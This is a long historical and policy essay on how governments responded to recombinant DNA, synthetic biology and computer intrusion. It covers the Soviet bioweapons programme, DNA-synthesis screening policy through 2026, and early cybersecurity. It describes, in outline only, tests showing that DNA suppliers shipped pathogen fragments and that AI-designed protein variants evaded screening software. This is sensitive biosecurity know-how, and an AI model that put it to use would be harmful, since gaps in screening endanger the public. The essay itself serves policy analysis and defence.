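*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) explains that every institution that takes NIH money has to follow the guidelines, and that private companies have followed them voluntarily. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, which would be ruinous for most medical schools, while a drug company using its own money risked only its reputation. Tying the rules to funding let NIH act without waiting for Congress, but it also meant that one agency both promoted and policed the research.

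Industry was already interested in recombinant DNA, and Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle all sent scientists to Asilomar. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly applied for a patent on a key gene-splicing method. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

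Some people outside science wanted firmer rules. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier kinds of experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted such work for several months and asked a panel of residents to study it. In early 1977 the city let the work go ahead under an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, compulsory for everyone in Cambridge, including companies. The federal government had not imposed such a requirement nationally.

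In the same year, members of Congress introduced several bills to put recombinant DNA research under federal law, whoever paid for it. Biologists lobbied against them, the fears were already subsiding, and none passed. Berg counts this as a success in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), his account for the Nobel Prize website, where he writes that scientists' openness and prudence benefited them in the long run and that the country avoided restrictive legislation. But the bills' failure also meant that no federal statute on recombinant DNA covered privately funded laboratories.

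NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s as experience accumulated. Berg writes that hundreds of millions of experiments have been done since then with no documented hazard to public health, and he accepts that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, however, NIH loosened some requirements but tightened others, and later added synthetic DNA to the guidelines. Rules aimed at research that could be turned into a weapon came only decades later, with synthetic biology.

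### Why Asilomar left out weapons

The scientists did think about weapons. Three working groups prepared papers for the Asilomar conference, and the plasmid group included Richard Novick, a microbiologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Just before the meeting, this group wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard. It wanted the conference to call for an international treaty expressly banning the construction of altered microbes for any military purpose.

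David Baltimore, a biologist on the organising committee, set biological warfare aside in his opening remarks. He said that many of those present had long cared about the subject and that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but he told them the meeting "is not designed to deal with that question".

Weapons came up again in the last session. Some participants tried to add a statement that certain experiments were too dangerous for anyone ever to do, and Berg and Baltimore resisted. Someone asked why the plasmid group's words on weapons were missing from the draft. Baltimore answered that the organisers had left them out deliberately, because the meeting was split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about the right of free inquiry. Berg then offered a compromise, that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment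 available at the time, and only a few people voted against it. Because the new wording was about safety equipment, a weapons laboratory with good enough equipment could have complied with it.

Berg gave a different reason in his 2004 account, where he says that weapons, gene therapy and modified crops were all "still far in the future", whereas laboratories were already planning the experiments that worried the organisers. The meeting lasted only a few days, and the organisers expected others to take up the remaining issues once these became pressing. That is a fair defence of a short agenda, but it is hard to reconcile with Baltimore's opening remarks, in which he treated the weapons danger as already serious.

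The historian Susan Wright, who has written a book on the politics of the episode, gives a less charitable explanation. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she argues that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Biosafety Now campaigns for tighter control of dangerous research, so it had a reason to choose that passage. Of the three explanations, Baltimore's is probably the best evidence because he gave it at the time, on tape. It suggests that the organisers knew the issue was serious and feared it would prevent an agreement.

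Matthew Meselson might have argued the other side. He was a Harvard molecular biologist who had isolated one of the first enzymes that cut DNA, and he was an expert on biological warfare. His friendship with Henry Kissinger had helped bring about President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up American biological weapons. Cobb found nothing in Meselson's papers about Asilomar, and apparently nothing in Berg's about inviting him. It is hard to say how much difference his presence would have made. When Francis Crick, Watson's partner in the DNA discovery, consulted him about biological weapons in 1968, before gene splicing existed, Meselson described the known germs and toxins and did not mention engineered ones.

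Soon after Asilomar, Baltimore said at another meeting that a treaty against biological warfare would be a good idea. An official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called to tell him that one already existed, and that it covered the development of new weapons. American and Soviet representatives had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The member states formally agreed at their first review conference in 1980 that it applied to weapons made with recombinant DNA.

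### Biopreparat

The convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, with no provision for verifying compliance. Imperiale and Casadevall attribute this partly to biological weapons programmes being harder to identify than nuclear ones. Factories need much the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines as for weapons.

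According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the Soviet Union was already breaking the convention when it signed. The Soviet documents remain secret, so Zilinskas relies mainly on former weapons scientists, including some defectors. He and a co-author interviewed many of them. Few of these scientists had clearance to know how their leaders made decisions, so his account of the programme's existence and scale is firmer than his account of the motives behind it.

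Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Its main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist who rose quickly in the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only the military would pay for it to catch up. He supposedly said that the leadership would refuse money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas cannot tell whether the quotation is genuine, but several former scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons for their own sake. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, also had reason to welcome the idea, because some officers thought that nuclear weapons had made his programme pointless.

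A secret Soviet edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which began work in about 1974 as an apparently civilian organisation. A second edict that year, on biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, gave the new Soviet biological institutes a peaceful purpose, which many of them did serve. The secret part included a programme called Ferment, which worked on weapons against people, and another called Ekology, which worked on weapons against animals and crops.

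American openness did not reassure the Soviet side. The United States destroyed its biological weapons in front of American and foreign reporters, and in August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister see a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory. He complained that the visit was superficial. All the scientists Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers said that American weapons work continued and the Soviet Union had to keep up. An American army journal had added to Soviet suspicion by publishing an article in 1970 on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain populations. Zilinskas explains that in Moscow such an article would have meant official approval, so Soviet officers may well have assumed the same of the American one.

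The dates also limit what Asilomar could have achieved. The Soviet decision came before Berg's group published its first recombinant molecule, and more than three years before the meeting. It is uncertain whether anyone there knew of the decision. Cobb writes in his essay that the members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the weapons programme, but he gives no source, so the claim needs confirmation.

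A better-documented encounter took place in Moscow in October 1986, when delegations from the American and Soviet academies of sciences met to discuss the control of biological weapons, according to a National Academy of Sciences summary. They met at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov directed. According to one American's notes in the Meselson Archive, Ovchinnikov was away on business in Europe. In a later interview, his successor as director named the institute among those chosen to carry out the secret decrees, though he described their purpose as defending the country against biological threats.

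### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax, and more than 60 died. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a common source of the disease. Western scientists disagreed for years about this explanation, and Meselson was among those who found it plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. In 1994 the team reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat would not easily explain.

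As far as is known, the anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from natural strains, so the outbreak was not a misuse of recombinant DNA. But it showed that the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was keeping enough anthrax to kill people across a city. Any member state could have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but nobody had the right to inspect the site.

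In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly stated that the United States had been monitoring the offensive programme for decades, and it devoted a section to the Sverdlovsk facility. But American intelligence agencies lacked proof that would convince a sceptic, because Soviet secrecy was extreme even by cold war standards. Zilinskas reports that biological weapons carried a higher classification than nuclear ones because the convention was about to make them illegal.

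Proof of the Soviet programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, later known as Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. That year Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Russian officials have since gone back to insisting that it was purely defensive.

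Researchers and a health agency dealt with the risk of accidents less than two years after the call for a pause. Soviet use of the same technique for weapons went unconfirmed for about fifteen years after Biopreparat began work, and eighteen after the edict that created it. This is partly because accidents were an easier problem. The biologists who feared them wanted to cooperate, published their results and had their salaries paid by NIH, whereas the Soviet programme was secret.

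### The case for Asilomar

Berg mainly defends the conference by arguing that it earned public trust, because the scientists with the most to gain from continuing had stopped their own experiments and argued about the dangers in front of reporters. He adds that the matter was settled before a permanent opposition could form, and doubts that the same method would work for disputes about money or religion. Imperiale and Casadevall call the result a remarkable success that eventually produced insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

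Berg's figure of hundreds of millions of harmless experiments is harder to use in defence of the guidelines. If the experiments were never dangerous, as he now believes, the guidelines did little to prevent accidents. Their main achievement would then be political. They let useful work continue while the evidence came in and gave NIH a way to loosen its rules gradually, which seems worth a year or two of delay.

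Asilomar's defenders can also argue that biologists were never responsible for solving the weapons problem. Both superpowers had already signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and a declaration from a conference in California would not have deterred the Soviet military. On this view, the failure lay with the governments that had agreed to a treaty without inspections. This seems mostly right. The strongest reply is that a public statement on weapons would at least have prompted biologists to watch for such work, and might have brought people like Meselson into their discussions sooner.

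Imperiale and Casadevall also defend the convention, noting that in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether states have obeyed the ban on making biological weapons, since the Soviet Union broke the ban for two decades without any documented attack of this kind.

### The five dates

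Accidents and weapons need separate columns because the official response to one is almost no guide to the response to the other. The figures in brackets are years since the demonstration.

| Stage | Laboratory accidents | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1972: Berg's group publishes a recombinant molecule | The same |
| First official recognition | October 1974: NIH sets up its advisory committee (2) | 1975: a US arms control official tells Baltimore that the treaty covers new weapons (3) |
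| First dedicated rule or body | The same committee (2), then the guidelines of June 1976 (4) | 1980: treaty members agree that the ban covers recombinant DNA (8) |
| First enforced binding rule | 1977: Cambridge ordinance (5) | None that anyone could enforce against a state |
| First serious harm or misuse | None documented | Soviet programme, ordered in 1971 (before the demonstration) |

The entry for a binding rule on accidents depends on how strictly one reads "force of law". From 1976, a year before Cambridge acted, most university biologists had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their grants. If the guidelines don't count, the row would have no national entry.

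In the Soviet entry, misuse means developing weapons, because nobody has shown that the programme's engineered strains were ever used in an attack. The date given is when that misuse began. Based on what Western governments could prove at the time, the cell would have stayed blank until 1989.

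## Synthetic biology, 2001 to 2026: guidance long before law

The rules that followed Asilomar dealt with accidents in laboratories that already had the genes they were studying. By 2000 a biologist could instead send a sequence to a company, which would build the gene. Within a few years American officials recognised that someone could use this service to make a dangerous virus. They responded with advice to the sellers and, much later, conditions on research grants. At the end of 2026 the United States still has no law that requires every seller of DNA to check its orders.

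### DNA by post

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A customer orders DNA by sending a company a file of these letters. The company builds the chain chemically and posts it, so the customer can get a gene, such as the one that makes a jellyfish glow, without a sample of the organism. Synthetic biologists and vaccine developers rely on such orders.

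Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* reports that dozens, perhaps hundreds, of companies sell genes, often for less than ten cents a letter, so a gene of 1,000 letters often costs under $100. Some laboratories make their own DNA on a benchtop synthesiser.

Governments had controlled dangerous germs much as they control explosives, by listing them and restricting who could hold them. That makes sense while every dangerous germ descends from an existing sample, but it is not enough if a company can build a germ's genes from a published sequence. Lists also identify germs by name, so they may miss a mild organism that a biologist has made dangerous.

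### The anthrax letters

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody began mailing anthrax spores to American news organisations, and later to two senators. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports 22 infections and five deaths. Some 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

American law already had a list of dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The list was created in the 1990s after a man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail. But laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received the listed germs. A laboratory that had kept anthrax for years did not have to tell anyone, so investigators had no complete list of places to look.

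Congress changed this quickly. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to hold a biological agent without a peaceful reason, though most of that law was a response to the September attacks. An act of June 2002 required every laboratory with a select agent to register it and everyone who worked with one to pass an FBI check, and officials could prosecute people who didn't comply. Armies had developed anthrax as a weapon decades earlier, but the 2002 act came less than nine months after the first anthrax letter.

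The response was fast, but it did not fit the attack well. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had legal access to the anthrax. The new staff checks might have raised questions about him, but the register would have recorded only that his laboratory was entitled to its stocks.

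### Five warnings

About a month after the 2002 act, Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook, in New York State, reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from mail-order DNA and a published sequence. Poliovirus was not a select agent, but that mattered less than the general finding that a virus could now be made starting from its written genetic sequence.

A different kind of warning had come from Australia in 2001. Researchers trying to control plagues of mice by making the animals infertile accidentally made the mousepox virus deadlier. Their altered virus killed mice that normally survive the disease, including many they had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is a relative of smallpox.

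In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people and then died out. The rebuilt virus was highly lethal to mice, showing that an extinct virus could be brought back in a dangerous form.

The next warning, in 2006, was about companies that sell DNA. *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, in The Scientist, recalls that a *Guardian* reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by post. The reporter received a harmless fragment of 78 letters, out of roughly 186,000 in the whole virus. The delivery showed that a seller would send such a fragment to a private address, but it didn't show what the buyer could have done with it.

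Canadian researchers announced in 2017, and published in 2018, that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. A WIRED podcast, in a transcript on Podchaser, puts the cost at $100,000 and explains that the work caused alarm because, if a small team could rebuild horsepox, somebody might rebuild smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980. The horsepox genome is nearly thirty times as long as that of poliovirus, which gives some idea of how far the technique had advanced in fifteen years.

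All four laboratory results came from experienced virologists. Skill was probably a bigger barrier than access to DNA, and researchers have only recently begun to test how far AI lowers that barrier for novices.

### The advisory board and the bird flu papers

Officials dealt with research and the sale of DNA separately. The first serious proposal on research came from a National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, in a report released in 2003 and dated 2004. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. It wanted the biosafety committees that universities already had under the 1976 NIH guidelines to do much of the reviewing.

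The government acted fairly quickly on one recommendation, setting up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 as a panel of outside experts who could only advise. The board reviewed the 1918 influenza work in 2005 and supported publication. In 2007 it proposed a system for reviewing risky research, but the government did not adopt one for nearly five years. In his preface to Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), the physicist Robert Rosner notes considerable opposition from biologists to any limit on access to research findings.

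The delay ended after research on H5N1 bird flu, a strain that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two groups, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered forms of the virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. NIH had paid for both projects. Nobody had to review them for misuse at the start, so the board first saw them as finished manuscripts.

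In December 2011 the board recommended, for the first time, that *Science* and *Nature* print a study's conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials hoped to give the full papers to the researchers and health authorities who needed them, but no system for doing so existed, and it was unclear who would decide who qualified. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in similar work, which lasted about a year.

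Supporters of full publication argued that countries with infected poultry could watch for the dangerous changes, and that many scientists had already seen the results. Opponents answered that a pandemic could kill so many people that even a small chance of helping someone start one was unacceptable. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favored publication. At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's airborne virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had implied. Michael Osterholm, a member who had wanted restrictions, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Both papers appeared in full by June.

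The Dutch government used export controls to make Fouchier obtain a licence before he sent his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and got the licence. Joseph Meyer had invoked the same kind of rule against American cryptographers in 1977.

### Research rules from 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the American government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern". Federal agencies now had to review projects that combined any of 15 listed germs and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. A September 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions similar duties from the following year. Mousepox was not on the list, so a repeat of the 2001 experiment that had raised the alarm would not have required review.

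Accidents, more than terrorism, led to the next two changes. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review for work on potential pandemic germs. In its early years the review panel considered only a handful of projects, because it saw only those that funding agencies referred to it.

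Disputes over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory sustained pressure for wider rules. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy that covered many more pathogens and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to replace it.

They took more than fourteen months. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS, dates the new policy's approval to 20 July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for some research abroad. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each review a project and attest that it falls outside the banned categories, and an independent body will examine potentially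 dangerous work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy. He argued that some research is too risky to pursue, and that everyone in biomedical research should assess risks and be accountable for reporting them.

The most important change for the mousepox problem is the move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research, which Galen Cobb (2026) describes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This approach could catch a mild virus that an experiment makes deadly, but it also demands more judgement. ASPR criticises the older policies as complex and subjective, yet two honest reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a germ is on a list than on how bad an experiment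 might turn out to be. The ban works through federal money, as the NIH guidelines did in 1976, so it largely doesn't cover companies that pay for their own research.

### The sellers' honour system

Companies acted on DNA sales before the government did. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American history as "a progression of reactive steps" by both. By its account, private organisations took the first steps after the poliovirus result, and by the mid-2000s had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

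In gene synthesis screening, software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. If the software finds a worrying match, an employee investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The company would probably fill an order for part of a toxin gene from a laboratory that studies the toxin, but it should refuse the same order from somebody with no laboratory.

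NSABB recommended common standards in 2006. In November 2009 several leading companies, now organised as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, published a joint screening protocol. That same month HHS published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), whose stated purpose was to reduce the risk that people with ill intent would exploit commercial synthesis. HHS received 22 responses during the 60-day comment period and issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), on 13 October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, with no penalty for companies that ignored it, and HHS did not revise it for thirteen years.

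Over those years screening became a heavier burden on the companies that did it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a near match takes a highly paid employee's time. If investigating one flagged order costs $100, that is a tenth of the price of a $1,000 order but the full price of a $100 order. A competitor who doesn't screen saves the money and may also win the customer. Gronvall wanted all federally funded researchers to be required to buy from companies that followed the guidelines, so that screening would bring in business instead of losing it.

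In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, makes the same complaint, calling the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". Companies rarely ask for regulation of their own business, but these suppliers had a commercial reason to, since a legal duty would also apply to their cheaper rivals.

### Two tests of screening

In October 2023 a team linked to Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT tested the honour system. With the FBI's approval, the team placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The virus is a select agent, so a laboratory needs federal permission to hold it, but the suppliers broke no law by sending the pieces.

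The result is bad for voluntary screening, because the companies that signed up to the honour system did not do noticeably better than the rest. It is weak evidence of how close anyone is to an attack, since the team had expert knowledge of both the virus and the screening, and turning DNA into a working virus takes further skill.

A study led by Microsoft researchers, which *Science* published in October 2025, tested only the screening software. The team used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, on a computer. It ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the sequences because such software looks for resemblance to known threats.

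The researchers told the software's makers before the public, as people who find flaws in computer programs often do. Hindustan Times reports that the screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The updated programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that the team judged most likely to keep their harmful function. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory for this test, so it is uncertain how many would have worked. The journal also left some data out of the published paper and let a separate organisation decide which researchers could see them. No such arrangement existed when NSABB wanted one for the bird flu papers.

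The repair took months, whereas HHS took thirteen years to revise its guidance. The repair was quick partly because a few organisations write most of the software. But it helps only if sellers use the software and act on its warnings.

### From advice to a condition on grants

HHS revised its guidance in the same month as the MIT-linked test, extending it beyond sellers. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, customers should help verify anyone they pass worrying sequences to, and makers of benchtop machines should screen sequences before the machines produce them. The guidance was still voluntary.

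President Biden's executive order on AI, also issued in October 2023, created the incentive that Gronvall had suggested. Agencies that fund life-science research would make screening a condition of funding, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released on 29 April 2024, gave those agencies 180 days to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed its practices, with suppliers attesting to their own compliance.

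Researchers were to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 90 days, until early August 2025, to update the framework. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), EBRC welcomed this as a chance to build regular updates into the standards. In June 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still stated that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that a new one was not yet available. The old framework had scheduled stricter screening for 13 October 2026, and that date also passed before the replacement came out.

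OSTP issued the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, calculates in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy was 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027. From then on, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

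The 2024 framework already contained a purchasing rule on paper, although some reports call the 2026 policy the first requirement of its kind. The 2026 policy adds outside checks. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening software, instead of relying mainly on suppliers' own word. NIST will also test suppliers with trial orders, much as the MIT-linked team did, and HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

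Biosecurity specialists have mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, collects several of their views. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall points out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers are allowed, though not required, to buy back. She regards screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

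Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security, wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. In the MIT-linked test, 2 of 38 suppliers, about 5 per cent, refused the order. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write for the charity in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that reaching its goals depends on securing the benchtop machines, and that as far as they can tell "not a single person works on this full-time". They add that advances in AI and DNA assembly may force them to rethink screening itself.

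### Buyers with private money

As of December 2026, no rule requires all American sellers to screen. A company that sells only to private customers can ignore the new policy, and a private buyer can choose such a company. NTI expects that suppliers with both private and other customers may screen everyone, but they don't have to. A later president could also rewrite the policy, because it rests on executive authority rather than a statute.

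Congress has considered several bills to close the gap. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 did not pass. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require every company selling to American customers to screen its orders, with audits and adversarial tests. Another bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop the technical standards. A House bill on DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law by mid-November, and NTI was already aiming for a combined version early in the next Congress.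 Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Industry opposition does not explain the delay. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the organisers. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* names Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies among the manufacturers. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* also lists Martin Hellman as a signatory, who had once resisted the NSA's attempts to restrict his publications. Lack of knowledge has so far kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, and the signatories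 feared that AI would change that.

Hopkins (2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*) attributes the delay in legislation partly to congressional gridlock. The absence of an attack probably matters too. The 2002 law on select agents passed the year after the anthrax letters, whereas nobody has been hurt by a virus made from mail-order DNA. This explanation is a guess from two cases, and Congress may simply have been better at passing laws in 2002.

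Hopkins also says American rules could reach abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen. Britain published its own voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would put legal duties on sellers of synthetic DNA across the European Union, whoever the customer is. The proposal goes further than the American policy, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before it becomes law.

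### The five dates

Research and DNA orders need separate columns, since the government handled them through different rules. The figures in brackets are years since the demonstration.

| Stage | Research oversight | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2001: the mousepox result | 2002: poliovirus from made-to-order DNA |
| First official recognition | 2004: the government sets up NSABB (3) | 2006: NSABB recommends screening standards (4) |
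| First dedicated rule or body | The same board (3), then the policy of March 2012 (11) | October 2010: HHS guidance (8) |
| First enforced binding rule | None in law; conditions on institutions with federal grants from 2015 (14) | None in law; verified conditions on federal grants from 2027 (25) |
| First serious misuse | None documented | None documented |

The entries for binding rules count a condition on a grant, which someone can avoid by using other money. Under a stricter definition, both cells would still be empty after 25 years. The table omits the 2024 rule on buying DNA because suppliers certified themselves and a replacement was ordered within days of the rule taking effect.

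The anthrax letters don't fit either column, because the attacker used a natural germ that armies had long known how to use. The binding law came less than nine months after the first letter.

The blank cells for misuse deserve some caution. Making a virus from DNA is still hard, which may be the main reason that nobody is known to have used one in an attack. But a state programme could stay hidden, as Biopreparat did for about fifteen years.

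## Cyber intrusion, 1967 to 2026: warnings without an owner

Computer intrusion, unlike mail-order DNA, has led to many known attacks. Spies, thieves and students have been breaking into other people's computers since at least the early 1980s, and experts described the danger well before that. American officials made intrusion a crime fairly early, but took far longer to put anyone in charge of protecting the banks, hospitals and pipelines that intruders attack.

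### Ware's question

By the mid-1960s several people could use one computer at the same time from their own desks, over telephone lines. In April 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the American military, described the risks at a conference in Atlantic City. Someone could tap a line to steal information. A dishonest operator could replace the program that kept users apart with a rigged one, and a skilful user could alter the software without the staff noticing.

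*Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) compared computers that held military secrets with those that held private information. Both needed much the same technical defences, but only the military computers had a security officer backed by federal regulations. Ware asked who would do this job for a business, and whether its owner had to take the manufacturer's word that the software contained no hidden way in. He thought private systems might need an enforcement body like the military's.

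Ware also saw that companies would buy only as much protection as their own information was worth to them, ignoring the harm that a breach does to others. In 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target after getting into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The contractor had few secrets of its own, so it had little reason to pay for strong security.

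He was less sure who the attackers would be. He thought it would probably be hard for anyone to attack a company on the scale that spies attack governments, but he wondered whether a foreign government might one day use its professionals against private networks.

The Pentagon reacted within months, setting up a task force in October 1967 on protecting classified information in shared computers, with Ware as chairman. The task force's February 1970 report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, opens by admitting that a well-stocked technical library already held everything in it. Officials classified it as Confidential anyway, because readers might take it for government policy. Ware later credited the report with launching computer security in the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. But it stayed classified for nine years, so companies had to manage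 without it for most of the 1970s.

### A president watches a film

On 4 June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film a teenager has his computer dial telephone numbers until a military computer answers, and he nearly starts a nuclear war. Ware had advised the screenwriters. He told them the air defence command was wrong to claim it was cut off from the outside world, because officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends.

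Four days later Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think", according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*. Fifteen months of memos and meetings followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The focusing event was a fictional film that got the president to ask the government's experts about the danger. The film seems to have told the experts themselves nothing new, since the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer had worked at NSA and already knew about the danger.

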